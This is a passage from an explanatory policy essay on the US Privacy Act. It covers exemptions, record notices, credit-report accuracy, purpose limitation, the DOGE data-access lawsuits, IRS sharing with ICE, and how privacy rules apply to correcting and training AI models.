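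Seven narrower exemptions cover classified information, other investigative files, records used to protect the president, statistical records, and some material from hiring, testing and military promotion. They remove the rights to see and amend records, but not the agency's duty to keep them accurate. If an agency denies someone a benefit because of material in a civil investigative file, it generally has to show her that material, unless doing so would expose a confidential source.

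Courts seldom second-guess an agency's use of the broad law enforcement exemption. The Act lets a judge privately read records that an agency withholds under the seven narrower exemptions, but does not provide for this under the broad ones. The Seventh Circuit has held that an agency's published reason for an exemption need not fit the particular record in dispute. The D.C. Circuit was stricter in *Powell v. Department of Justice* (1988). It ruled that an agency could not use the exemption to refuse to disclose or amend "objective, noncontroversial information" such as a person's race, sex or correct address. In 2012, a federal court in California let Customs and Border Protection rely on exemptions it issued after the plaintiff asked for his records.

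The Federal Bureau of Prisons has used the exemption most thoroughly. It exempted its central inmate files from the access and amendment provisions and, in August 2002, from the duty to keep records accurate. Federal inmates still sue over allegedly false entries, and the Department of Justice ranks these claims among the most frequently litigated under the Privacy Act, but courts consistently dismiss them. An inmate may be able to get part of the file through the Freedom of Information Act, because an agency cannot use a Privacy Act exemption to withhold what that law would release. However, the Freedom of Information Act does not give anyone a right to correct records.

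Agencies have good reason to keep a suspect from reading an open investigation, since she could identify informants or destroy evidence. Investigators also have to write down tips before they know which are true. Neither reason applies well to a prison's file on someone already convicted, which staff use for years to make decisions about that person. The seven narrower exemptions let an agency keep a record secret but still require the agency to get it right.

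### What the notices exposed

The notices produced the first official count of federal record systems based on reports that agencies were legally required to make. In a report for GAO, *Agencies' Implementation of and Compliance with the Privacy Act Can Be Improved*, Lowe (1978) put the total at 6,753 systems with 3.85 billion records at the end of 1976. Senator Ervin's survey had found far fewer systems two years earlier, but agencies had answered it voluntarily, and the Act's definition also includes paper files.

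GAO's auditors visited 28 offices and found three systems with no published notice. Officials also told them that the Act had led agencies to destroy record systems nobody needed. Having to describe a system made officials ask why they had it, a benefit that didn't depend on the public reading the notices. Few people asked for corrections. The auditors thought agencies were making "a concerted effort" and blamed most violations on misreading the law or not knowing it.

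Logging disclosures was the expensive part, taking $9.4 million of the $36.6 million that agencies spent on operating under the Act in the year to September 1976. The federal student loan office estimated that it made 35 million routine disclosures a year and would need a $50 million to $80 million computer system to log each one. It planned instead to wait until someone asked, then reconstruct roughly when a disclosure had happened and who had received the record. Lowe was not confident that this solved the problem. Software can now log disclosures at little cost, but Trahan's office finds that people still have no practical tool for looking at the logs.

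Agencies were worse at keeping notices current than at publishing them. GAO's *Privacy Act System Notices* (1987) examined 53 notices and found that 29 needed updating. Seven did not meet the requirement to notify Congress, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the public in advance, and agencies had failed to report 12 changes to their systems. GAO's *Privacy Act* (2003) estimated that agencies fully met the requirement to explain their exemptions, but complied only 71 percent of the time with the requirement to check a record's accuracy before sending it outside the federal government. Checking records takes staff time for as long as a system runs, whereas an agency can explain an exemption once in writing.

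Hardly anyone outside government reads the notices. For its 2008 review, GAO consulted privacy officials at six agencies and a panel of 12 outside experts. The officials often said a notice's main function was legal compliance and conceded that the wording might not help the public much. Some notices listed exemptions only by paragraph number. Readers of the *Federal Register* website could not easily tell which notices were still in force, and officials said a notice could be hard to find even for someone who knew the system's name.

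In February 2026, Trahan's office similarly reported that agencies often take months or years to update a notice, if they do it at all, and tend to write it so broadly that it commits them to little. It cites the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which found that the FBI ran its large biometric database for years under notices written for very different systems. Trahan's office also thinks the slow process deters well-meaning officials from improving services. Trahan is a Democrat writing against a Republican administration, but GAO had made similar criticisms under two earlier Republican presidents.

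Even after finding the right notice, a person requesting a record from the Department of the Interior must cite that notice and specify the office that keeps the record, a date range and the place where staff created the record. She would have to repeat this process for every system at every agency to learn everything the government has on her.

The researchers and journalists who do read the notices can warn everyone else, and a lawyer can hold an agency to what it published, but only if the notice is specific and appears before the agency starts using the data. These uses are a reason to keep the formal notice, as GAO's experts and officials advised, while adding a short plain summary and a single government website for everyone else.

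Trahan's office would go further and replace the notices with a searchable public inventory, partly modeled on Estonia's, which lists the fields in every government database, why the government collects them and which law allows it. Her office would add a private page where each person could see their own records and who had received them. That would make the right of access usable for the first time, though a thief with one person's login could then read all of that person's records.

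### The credit bureaus

Congress had given people similar rights against credit bureaus in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, four years before the Privacy Act. These private companies collect records of people's loans and payments and sell them as reports to lenders, landlords and employers. At first a bureau only had to tell a consumer the "nature and substance" of her file. Congress later gave her a right to the contents and, in 2003, to a free report every year from each of the three national bureaus. If she disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, usually by asking the lender that supplied it. It must then correct or delete anything it finds wrong or cannot verify. The Privacy Act does not require agencies to delete what they cannot verify, so an agency in doubt can refuse to change a record.

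The 1970 law also gives people better notice of when to check their files. A lender that turns down an applicant because of a credit report has to inform her and name the bureau that supplied it. She learns about the file just after it has counted against her, without having to search an official journal. Under the Privacy Act, an agency can usually decide against someone without telling her which record it relied on.

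Credit reports are also one of the few kinds of personal record whose accuracy anyone has measured nationally. Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to study it, and the agency published the main results in December 2012. The researchers reviewed 2,968 reports from the three bureaus with 1,001 randomly selected consumers. Participants who found a possible error that could affect their credit score filed a formal dispute, and the researchers then had the corrected reports rescored.

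Of the 1,001 people, 262 (26 percent) found at least one such error. The bureaus changed a report for 206 (21 percent), and the score changed for 129 (13 percent). About 5 percent of the sample moved into a better risk category, which usually means cheaper loans. Mistakes were common, but most did little damage. These figures could be too high or too low. A bureau must delete what it cannot verify, so some deleted entries may have been true, and some entries it left alone may have been false.

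In 2015, the Commission reported on a follow-up survey of people whose disputes had not ended as they wished. Of the 121 it reached, 84 still believed that their credit reports contained errors, and half of those planned to stop disputing them. In 2021, the magazine publisher Consumer Reports had nearly 6,000 volunteers check their reports, and 34 percent found at least one mistake, often in a name or address. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, so this result does not show that accuracy has declined since 2012. Most people in the Commission's study who asked for a correction got one, but an expert had helped them read their reports.

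### A small error rate on a long list

In a mass check, an agency runs a whole population through a database to pick out a few people. Even with a low error rate, most of the people it flags can be flagged wrongly. In an invented example, a state has 5 million registered voters, of whom 2,500 are not citizens. It compares the whole list with government records. The check catches 95 percent of the noncitizens and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the citizens.

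| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncitizens | 2,375 | 125 | 2,500 |
| Citizens | 24,988 | 4,972,512 | 4,997,500 |
| All voters | 27,363 | 4,972,637 | 5,000,000 |

The check is right about more than 99 percent of voters, but only about 9 percent of the people it flags are noncitizens (2,375 out of 27,363), because citizens outnumber noncitizens on the list by about 2,000 to 1. Many of the false flags could come from records that were once correct, such as an immigration file nobody updated after its subject became a citizen. That is why the Privacy Act requires records to be timely as well as accurate.

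Suppose the state writes to everyone it has flagged and removes those who do not send proof of citizenship. If one in ten wrongly flagged citizens misses the letter or cannot find the papers, the state removes about 2,500 citizens, more than the noncitizens it caught. The citizens have a right to correct the record, but this leaves 25,000 people to fix the state's mistakes. The state would do better to improve the data first. If it cut the false-flag rate to 0.05 percent, it would flag about 2,500 citizens, and nearly half of the people on its list would be noncitizens.

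States now run checks like this through SAVE, a federal system for checking citizenship, although the error rates above are not SAVE's. Before an agency cuts off a federal benefit payment because of a computer match, the U.S. Code generally requires it to verify the finding independently, notify the person and give her time to contest it. Congress did not extend that rule to voter rolls.

### Public lists of AI systems

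Federal agencies also publish inventories of their uses of AI. President Trump ordered them to start in 2020, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. The inventories for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses. Like the early system notices, the inventories have been patchy. In December 2023, GAO reported incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies whose inventories it examined.

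An inventory entry describes a tool and what the agency uses it for. It may disclose that the tool involves personal information, but it does not have to include what a person would need to find her own record, such as the sources of the data or the procedure for requesting it. The requirement also exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems. In that respect it is weaker than the 1974 law, which requires even the CIA to publish notices.

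GAO's panel of experts warned in a March 2026 report that people may not know when agencies use their data in AI, and may therefore struggle to pursue their rights. The panel identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy. GAO judged that OMB's guidance to agencies could address ten of them but fully addressed only two, which concern staff skills and the ability to expand AI use. The guidance partly addressed the other eight, including the lack of openness about how agencies use sensitive data. For example, OMB had told agencies to publish AI strategies but had not told them how to cover AI in a privacy impact assessment, the document in which an agency describes how a particular computer system handles personal data. OMB did not comment on the findings.

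An agency that buys a commercial model may not know what personal data went into it. In its guidance, OMB tells agencies without access to a model or its data to test the product in other ways, such as asking it questions and studying the answers. Such tests may show how well the tool works, but they cannot supply a list of sources for a public notice.

Two recent laws require developers to supply part of that list. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that have put a new general-purpose model on the market since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content. Companies with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template requires them to name large public datasets and the top 10 percent of internet domains they collected material from, ranked by the amount taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Companies must also disclose whether they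 trained on data from their own users. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including whether the datasets contain personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

Like the first half of a system notice, these summaries give categories of data and sources. A journalist could use them to discover that a developer had trained on a health forum. But neither law gives a person a way to ask whether the developer has her posts, or to see and contest them. A tool that let her search the training files for her own name or website would help more than a list of every page. Such a list would contain billions of addresses, so it would be useless to most readers, and it would point thieves to sensitive material. The developer would have to verify who was searching, as agencies do under the Privacy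 Act, or people could use the tool to look up others.

### Correcting what a model produces

European data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and some have tried to apply it to chatbots. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him. In March 2025 the group filed another complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, in an answer that also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

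If a clerk had typed the false statement about Holmen into a file, somebody could have found the entry, changed it and checked that the change had worked. But there may have been no entry, because a language model asked about an unfamiliar name can make up a plausible story that appears nowhere in its training data. Its answer may also change with the wording of the question, or from one try to the next. A developer can show that the model doesn't repeat the false statement in a thousand tests, but not that it never will. If the developer has released the weights, other people have copies that it cannot correct, and it has no log of disclosures to identify whom to notify.

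Some errors do come from a source, such as a news story that the newspaper later corrected. A developer can remove the story from the training data before training its next model, but this does not correct models already in use. Filtering by name is also imprecise, because a program cannot easily tell one Ana Ruiz from another. The economists of 1966 had the same difficulty with their two John Smiths.

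A filter on the model's output takes effect immediately, stopping any answer in which it detects a blocked name or statement. The model's weights do not change, so the false statement may still get through in a form the filter misses. The filter can also block too much. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write the name "David Mayer." OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT also stopped at the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the claim about him, but it also kept ChatGPT from naming him, or anyone else called Brian Hood, in any context.

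Retraining from scratch without the disputed pages is the surest way to remove what a model learned from them. This costs many millions of dollars for the largest models, so no developer will do it for one complaint, but a developer could collect requests and apply them all when it trains its next model. Retraining does not prevent false claims, though. A model trained on nothing about Holmen can still generate a false claim that he committed a crime, and might do so more readily than one trained on an accurate account of his life.

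Unlearning is meant to have the same effect as retraining a model, at a lower cost. In one common method, the developer reverses the training step for selected passages, making them less probable, while continuing to train on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. The results have often been shallow. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several methods and found that models treated this way kept, on average, 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 percent. The adjustments had been so small that rounding the weights erased many of them. Even when unlearning works, it removes a statement without putting the correct one in its place.

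Giving the model an accurate document to read when it answers is often more effective. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web, though the group objected that the false information might still be inside the model. Search helps only if there are reliable pages about the person, and for most private people there are none.

Government agencies are in a better position, because they have the files. If the benefits office's model writes a summary repeating that Ruiz missed her interview, and a caseworker saves it under her name, she can read and dispute it like any other record. The office also has to correct the original entry, or the model will probably repeat the mistake in its next summary. But if the caseworker reads the summary on screen and denies her claim without saving it, Ruiz has no record to request. The office should therefore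 save any model output that it uses in a decision about a person, and tell her when that output counts against her, as lenders must do with credit reports. Because the office would then keep more records about people, it would also need to set a date for deleting them that leaves her time to appeal.

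## Using data only for the purpose it was collected for

An agency can announce that a file exists, show it to the person it describes and correct every mistake in it, and still use it for something that person never expected. Ana Ruiz gave the benefits office her address so that it could pay her. If the office passes that address to police who are looking for people at a protest, the address is still accurate, and the transfer may even appear in her log of disclosures. Under the rule of purpose limitation, an organization may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for, unless it has consent or legal authority.

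Purpose limitation is distinct from consent, secrecy and data minimization. Consent is one way to lift the limit, but a legislature can also lift it without asking anyone. Secrecy concerns who sees the data, yet a caseworker who is allowed to open Ruiz's file breaks purpose limitation if he uses it to check up on her because she is his new tenant. Data minimization concerns how much the office collects and keeps, but an office that held only her address could still misuse it.

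### Consent and its exceptions

The 1973 committee wanted agencies to get people's consent for any new use of their information. The Privacy Act's general rule is close to that. It requires written consent before an agency discloses a record to anyone, but it has thirteen exceptions. Most are limited to a particular recipient or occasion, such as the Census Bureau, a court order or a medical emergency, but two are much more open-ended.

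The "need to know" exception lets an agency share a record with its own officers and employees "who have a need for the record in the performance of their duties." The routine use exception lets it share a record with recipients outside the agency, for published purposes compatible with the purpose the record was collected for.

The Act's consent rule covers only disclosure, although the committee's principle also covered use. When an agency wants to use its own records in a new way, its staff only have to show that they need the records for their duties, which the agency assigns. Ruiz's reason for handing over the information does not affect whether they can use it. The form must state the main purpose and routine uses of the information, so she gets some warning. But her only way to object is to leave the form blank and perhaps lose the benefit.

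Congress had a practical reason for the looser rule. A payroll office has to send employees' names to the Treasury so they can be paid, and employees would not want to sign a form approving that every month. William Moorhead, who managed the bill in the House, called listing every proper use of federal records "an impossible legislative task." Congress therefore let each agency write its own list.

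### What agencies have called compatible

The Act does not define "compatible," and courts have disagreed about what it means. In 1989 the Third Circuit considered a case in which the Navy had sent its investigative file on a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, the immigration service. The court required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the reason for gathering the information and the reason for disclosing it, and found none. The D.C. Circuit later asked only whether a disclosure would frustrate the original purpose, which is a much easier test to meet because very few disclosures do.

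Agencies have taken full advantage of this leeway. The Department of Transportation keeps a system in which consumers report trucking and moving companies that may have broken safety rules. Under its 2025 notice, cited by the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, the department may disclose those records to "foreign governments" for counterterrorism, which a person complaining about an unsafe truck would not guess. Since 2020, the notice for a Treasury payment system has allowed disclosure to identify, prevent or recover improper payments. The Treasury adopted this provision under the first Trump administration, the Biden administration kept it, and in 2025 government lawyers used it to defend the release of payment data outside the Treasury. In one of the disputed disclosures, a DOGE staff member emailed two officials at another agency a spreadsheet of names, transaction types and amounts.

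Presidents have also used the exception to make policy for the whole government. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to add a routine use that lets them send records to the Treasury to prevent fraud and improper payments. The Office of Management and Budget supplied the wording that August. It covers any record "relevant to review payment and award eligibility," which could include almost every file on a benefit, grant or loan. In 2017 the Obama administration told agencies to add routine uses for responding to data breaches. Trahan's office thinks the 2017 aim was reasonable but the wording was too broad.

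This problem was already clear in 1977, when the Privacy Protection Study Commission, a temporary body Congress had set up in the 1974 compromise, found that agencies were using the exception to pass records freely among investigators. The commission proposed also requiring disclosures to be consistent with what people could reasonably expect when they gave the information. It argued that compatibility "only takes account of the agency's point of view." Congress never adopted the proposed test.

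Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) describes how an agency could lawfully assemble a central database by following the Act's steps. The agency would publish a notice for a new system for preventing waste, fraud and abuse, and every other agency would then publish a routine use allowing it to send its records there. Opponents could argue that these uses were incompatible with the purposes the records were collected for, but supporters would have a respectable case, since stopping fraud is part of every agency's job.

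Trahan's office would abolish both open-ended exceptions and have Congress list the permitted purposes. That would give people a say through their representatives, which routine uses do not. It would also make officials wait for legislation whenever an unforeseen need arose, and Moorhead's objection still has some merit. The commission's test of reasonable expectations seems a better first step, because agencies could keep writing routine uses and courts would have a firmer standard for striking down the worst ones.

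### DOGE and the meaning of "need"

The need-to-know exception had its hardest test after January 20, 2025, when President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), first led by the businessman Elon Musk. Its stated task was to modernize federal technology. Trump ordered agencies to give DOGE "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records," consistent with the law. By June, people whose records were involved, or groups representing them, had filed at least a dozen lawsuits.

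DOGE sought Social Security Administration records that include bank account numbers and medical histories. A former acting chief of staff at the agency testified that its fraud reviews normally start with anonymized data, and that reviewers open files that identify people only when something looks suspicious. In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland imposed roughly that procedure. DOGE staff who had completed the usual training and background checks could see anonymized records, and could get specific records that identified people if they explained in writing why they needed them.

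The Supreme Court lifted those limits on June 6 in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025). In an unsigned order, the Court listed the four factors that govern such requests and, without explaining how they applied, concluded that the agency could give its DOGE team access "in order for those members to do their work." Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that the government had never shown why it needed records that identified people immediately. Justice Elena Kagan would also have denied the request. The order applied only while the case continued, so it allowed the access without deciding what "need" means.

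In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what it had told the lower court. It disclosed that members of the DOGE team had shared data in March 2025 through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved, and that the agency could not determine exactly what was on it. One member had also signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to compare voter rolls with other data and overturn election results in some states. The agency said it had seen no evidence that the group received any Social Security data. Even so, someone given access to find waste had begun to discuss using the data for elections, and the Supreme Court had ruled without knowing this.

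The court examined the facts more closely in the case over the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds records on tens of millions of current, former and aspiring federal workers. Unions and employees sued in February 2025, and Judge Denise Cote granted them a preliminary injunction that June after examining OPM's emails and hearing witnesses. In her *Opinion and Order* (2025) for the federal district court in Manhattan, she held that an agency discloses a record when it gives someone access, even if that person never logs in. She then asked whether the staff given access needed the records to do their assigned work.

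When OPM's acting director requested access for three engineers in late January, he wrote in an email, "Right now we don't have immediate plans to change anything," but added that they might need to move quickly. Most of those with access had not logged in by early March. OPM's own technology chief testified that the agency could grant an urgent request within minutes, so there was less reason to grant access in advance. A former official testified that he had helped modernize systems at two departments without seeing the personal data in them, because developers tested their changes without real records. Cote concluded that a belief that staff might need records later did not count as a need for them.

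She also doubted that all of them were OPM employees, as the exception requires. One engineer had been appointed or lent to several agencies at once and probably took direction from DOGE. If so, OPM broke the rule by giving him access, whatever his duties were.

On October 20, 2026, Cote ruled for the unions on these claims without a trial. She found violations of two provisions of the Privacy Act, the limit on disclosure and the duty to keep records secure and confidential, according to Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026). Trujillo is one of the unions' lawyers, but FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) describes the ruling the same way. Cote found no evidence that a modernization plan had prompted the access.

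The government had argued earlier that only four DOGE staff, all OPM employees, had logged in, and that courts should presume officials act properly. By 2026 it relied mostly on later events. According to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026), the government argued in its July brief that no DOGE staff member still had access, that OPM had found no evidence of anyone extracting or improperly sharing the plaintiffs' data, and that the court had no reason to order anything more. OPM had also adopted new procedures, and the temporary DOGE organization expired that month. Cote replied that OPM had broken the law despite the procedures it already had, and that nothing prevented it from doing so again. The government won on the plaintiffs' separate claim that DOGE had acted beyond its legal authority.

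Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The workers want the government to delete any data that DOGE staff extracted. In EFF's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also ask her to forbid disclosures that OPM justifies by a "need to be prepared" for future events. That ban would matter more than the deletion, since officials who want broad access can nearly always say they are preparing for something.

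Other courts have reached different results. *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge in Washington ruled for the government over the Treasury's payment data because the plaintiffs had not identified a final agency action, which the law they sued under requires. In a case about the Labor Department and two other agencies, the judge found the facts too disputed to rule for either side. The main dispute is whether DOGE staff really worked for the agencies whose records they used, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*. A separate suit by federal employees is going ahead in Washington.

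So the need test can restrain an agency, at least when a judge sees the emails. Trahan's office found that agencies seem to keep few records of who received access under this exception and why. Without a lawsuit, Cote would probably never have learned that the acting director had no immediate plans. Agencies could write a short reason for each grant of broad access with little effort, though even the unions did not argue that the Act requires them to.

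### Tax records and deportation

Congress set a stricter rule for tax returns in 1976, after Nixon's White House had tried to use them against its enemies. It amended the tax code to make returns confidential unless the code itself allows a disclosure, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cannot share them with another agency merely by publishing a routine use.

One of the code's exceptions lets federal investigators obtain certain information for non-tax criminal cases. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use this exception to give immigration officers the addresses of people under criminal investigation, including people who had stayed after a final order to leave. Immigrant groups sued. In May a judge in Washington declined to block the agreement because, as written, it followed the exception. An appeals court upheld that decision in February 2026.

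Under the agreement, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS about some 1.28 million people, and in August 2025 the IRS sent it addresses for about 47,000. The exception requires investigators to supply the taxpayer's name and address with the request, which keeps the IRS from being used as a directory to find people. Many of ICE's requests had an incomplete address or no real address. In November another judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, blocked the sharing, and the government appealed. The following February she calculated that the IRS had broken the law approximately 42,695 times. By then a judge in Massachusetts had barred ICE from using the addresses it had received.

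She could count the violations because Congress had written down what each request must contain, whereas violations of a standard like "compatible" could not be counted this way. But the detailed rule did not stop the IRS from sending the addresses, and a court cannot erase what immigration officers have already learned from them.

The dispute also shows why an agency might want purpose limitation for its own benefit. Immigrants without legal status pay billions of dollars in federal taxes, partly because the IRS long assured them that it would keep their returns confidential. The Budget Lab at Yale University estimated in 2025 that the agreement could cost the government around $300 billion in revenue over ten years. The estimate depends heavily on guesses about how many people would stop filing, but it is hard to dispute that revenue would fall.

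Ratnam (2025), in *DOGE's Plundering of Data Hastens Calls to Tighten Government Privacy Laws*, reports that 20 states filed a similar lawsuit over health records in July 2025, to stop the health department from sharing data that ICE could use for deportations. A judge in California temporarily halted the sharing in August, then in December allowed the department to share basic details such as addresses, but not medical information.

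### The case for reuse

People who want agencies to share more data have serious reasons. Federal agencies reported about $162 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2024. That figure includes fraud, honest mistakes and payments with missing paperwork, and a simple check would have saved some of the money. For years the Treasury could not use Social Security's full list of deaths to stop payments to dead people. Congress then gave it temporary access, and in five months the Treasury prevented or recovered more than $31 million in such payments. Musk's complaint that the government's databases "don't talk to each other" was accurate about cases like this one.

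Reuse can also spare people trouble. Schools enroll children for free meals by checking lists of families who already receive food assistance, so parents don't have to prove their poverty again. Students applying for federal aid can have the IRS send their income figures directly instead of copying them from a tax return. A strict purpose rule hurts the people least able to handle forms, and they may never learn what they missed. Trahan's office, which wants stronger privacy law, agrees that the Act makes low-risk sharing needlessly hard. It adds that officials facing a deadline often buy the data from commercial brokers instead, with no gain in privacy.

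None of these successes depended on open-ended access, however. Congress authorized each of them to use particular data for a particular purpose. The student aid system even asks for consent, although a student who refuses gets no federal aid and so isn't very free to say no. Broad claims about fraud have less support. When DOGE introduced new checks on benefit claims made to Social Security by telephone, the agency found that two claims out of 110,000 were probably fraudulent, according to an internal document that Brookings cites. The checks slowed retirement claims by 25 percent. This was one tool at one agency, so it doesn't show that sharing data never catches fraud, but it does suggest that officials should test a check on a sample before applying it to everyone. The staged access that the Maryland judge ordered would have allowed such a test, since a fraud investigator can find a suspicious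 pattern without knowing the names.

### Is training a compatible use?

Suppose the benefits office wants to train a model on its complaint letters. If the model only sorts new letters by subject so that each reaches the right desk, the use is close to the one Ruiz had in mind, and most people would call it compatible. If the office instead gives the letters to a company building a general assistant, the company might argue that better software helps every agency do its work. The D.C. Circuit's test could well allow this use, because training would not frustrate the handling of any complaint. The Third Circuit's test probably would not, and a person who wrote in about a lost document would hardly expect their letter to be used this way.

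The need-to-know exception also fits narrow uses better than broad ones. A developer training a sorting model may need the text of the letters, but usually not the names. The argument for training a general model on the files is that some of their contents may prove useful one day. Cote rejected that kind of reasoning about access for DOGE staff. Her ruling did not concern training, but an agency would have to explain why its developers' need is more definite than the DOGE staff's.

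European law requires an organization to have a legal basis for using personal data and, separately, to have collected the data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes." To use the data later for something else without consent or a specific law, the organization must weigh the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, the consequences for people and the safeguards.

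Developers usually choose "legitimate interests" as their legal basis for training on personal data. The developer must have a lawful interest, such as building a useful assistant. It must need the personal data, meaning it could not serve that interest as well with less. And the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest. In the 2024 opinion that set its test for anonymous models, the European Data Protection Board accepted that a developer could meet all three conditions. It told regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect, and warned that people who put something on a public page do not necessarily expect a company to train on it.

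The Higher Regional Court of Cologne, Germany, applied this reasoning in May 2025 when it rejected a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted that Meta had no equally effective and less intrusive way to reach its goal. It also gave weight to Meta's decision to use only public posts, remove some identifying details and let users object beforehand. The proceeding was urgent, so the court decided after a quick review.

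The best argument for the developers is that consent is impossible at this scale. Nobody can ask every person mentioned on billions of web pages, and most of those people will leave no recoverable trace in the model's weights. A model trained only on the words of people who agreed would also contain much less information about some languages and communities. The argument is weakest on the right to object, which European law offers to compensate for the lack of consent. Facebook users at least received a notice, but a person whose name appears in someone else's post, or on a site she has never visited, does not know she has anything to object to. An objection made after training also comes too late to affect that model.

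In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the developers' position into the GDPR, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, unless another law requires consent or people's interests outweigh the company's. Companies would have to minimize the data they use and give everyone an unconditional right to object. Another change would automatically treat reuse for scientific research as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, and would define research broadly enough to include commercial work. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Since the Board had already accepted legitimate interests in principle, the article on AI would mostly make developers' position more certain. The change on research could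 matter more, because a company that persuaded regulators its training was research would not have to show that its reuse of the data was compatible.

### Conversations with chatbots

The argument that asking permission is impossible does not apply to a company's own users, because the company has their accounts and can ask them on screen. Most large developers have instead chosen to train unless the user objects. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the policies of six big American developers in 2025 and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default.

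Anthropic had been an exception for its consumer products until August 2025, when it told users it would begin training on new and resumed conversations unless they turned the setting off. If they left it on, Anthropic would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. OpenAI also trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. In December 2025, Meta began putting people's conversations with its AI to a different second use, choosing the posts and advertisements they see, though not in the European Union or the United Kingdom.

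OpenAI and Anthropic give business customers better terms, promising not to train on their data by default. The companies can evidently provide the service without training on the conversations, so training is a separate purpose. They have a legitimate reason to want the data, since real conversations reveal mistakes that staff would not think to test for. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a setting that is already switched on is weak evidence that they agreed to training. A company that can ask users for permission should do so, and train only on the chats of those who agree. It would get less data, and those users might not be typical.

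American law barely regulates defaults. The Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrote its terms to allow AI training on data it had already collected. A prominent notice that future conversations will be used for training would largely avoid that problem.

### A purpose for a general-purpose model

A rule that limits data to the purpose it was collected for works only if the collector can say what that purpose is. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot say much, because its customers will decide later whether to use the model for writing poems or screening tenants. The developer could truthfully state the purpose as "to develop and improve AI," but like "preventing waste, fraud and abuse," that doesn't rule out any use.

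Regulators have tried to make the statement of purpose more exact. France's data protection authority expects the developer of a general-purpose system to name the type of system and the capabilities it can foresee. Britain's regulator treats training a model and building a particular application on it as different purposes, each needing its own justification. Separating the stages helps because someone who deploys a model to screen tenants can state that purpose exactly. It helps the people in the training data less, because they cannot withdraw their data from one application and leave it in another. A database manager can restrict the address field to the payments team, but developers have no reliable way to restrict parts of a model's weights like that.

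This is a strong reason for an agency not to train general models on case files. It can usually get the same help by letting a model read a file when a caseworker needs it. Someone can then state the purpose of each reading, and the software can log it. If Ruiz's address changes or a court forbids a use, the agency can update the file or restrict its use, which would be harder once the information was in the model's weights.

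This works only if the agency limits what the model can open. An agency could let an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, request one record at a time for a task that a named employee has assigned, and refuse requests that don't fit the task. Officials may be tempted to give the agent permanent access to every database it might someday need, as OPM's acting director did for his engineers. But if an agency can grant an engineer access in minutes, software can grant it to an agent in less than a second, so there is even less reason to grant it in advance.

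## Separate databases and the universal identifier

Purpose limitation works only while officials obey it or a court makes them. The people who defeated the National Data Center relied instead on the work it took to assemble a profile from scattered files, which few officials would do without a strong reason. Nobody had designed this inconvenience as a safeguard, but it was the main one people had in the 1960s. It worked best when the files shared no identifier.

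### A number for everyone

The Social Security number was already becoming that key. The government introduced it in 1936 to track workers' wages, and in 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt told federal agencies to use it for any new system of numbering people. Few did so until they had computers. The Internal Revenue Service adopted the number in the early 1960s, Medicare followed, and the Army was using it as a service number by the end of the decade.

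The advisory committee that wrote the five principles of 1973 considered whether the Social Security number should become a universal identifier, a label that one person keeps for life and every organization uses. It was a poor candidate. The committee reported that more than four million people had two or more numbers, and some numbers had more than one user. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer had included a sample card showing the real number of an executive's secretary, and over the years some 40,000 people gave that number as their own. The number also has no check digit, so a typing mistake often produces somebody else's number.

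A better number would have fixed these faults, but the committee did not want one. It expected that a universal identifier would tempt organizations to pool their records, until any decision about a person could draw on everything in that person's past. Americans who had failed in one town had long been able to start again in another, and a universal number would make that harder. It would also require a register of the whole population, which could become the framework for a national system of dossiers. The committee advised against any standard identifier that would encourage uncontrolled linkage. It thought some linkage was acceptable, but wanted the government to discourage linkage until the other safeguards were in law and had been shown to work.

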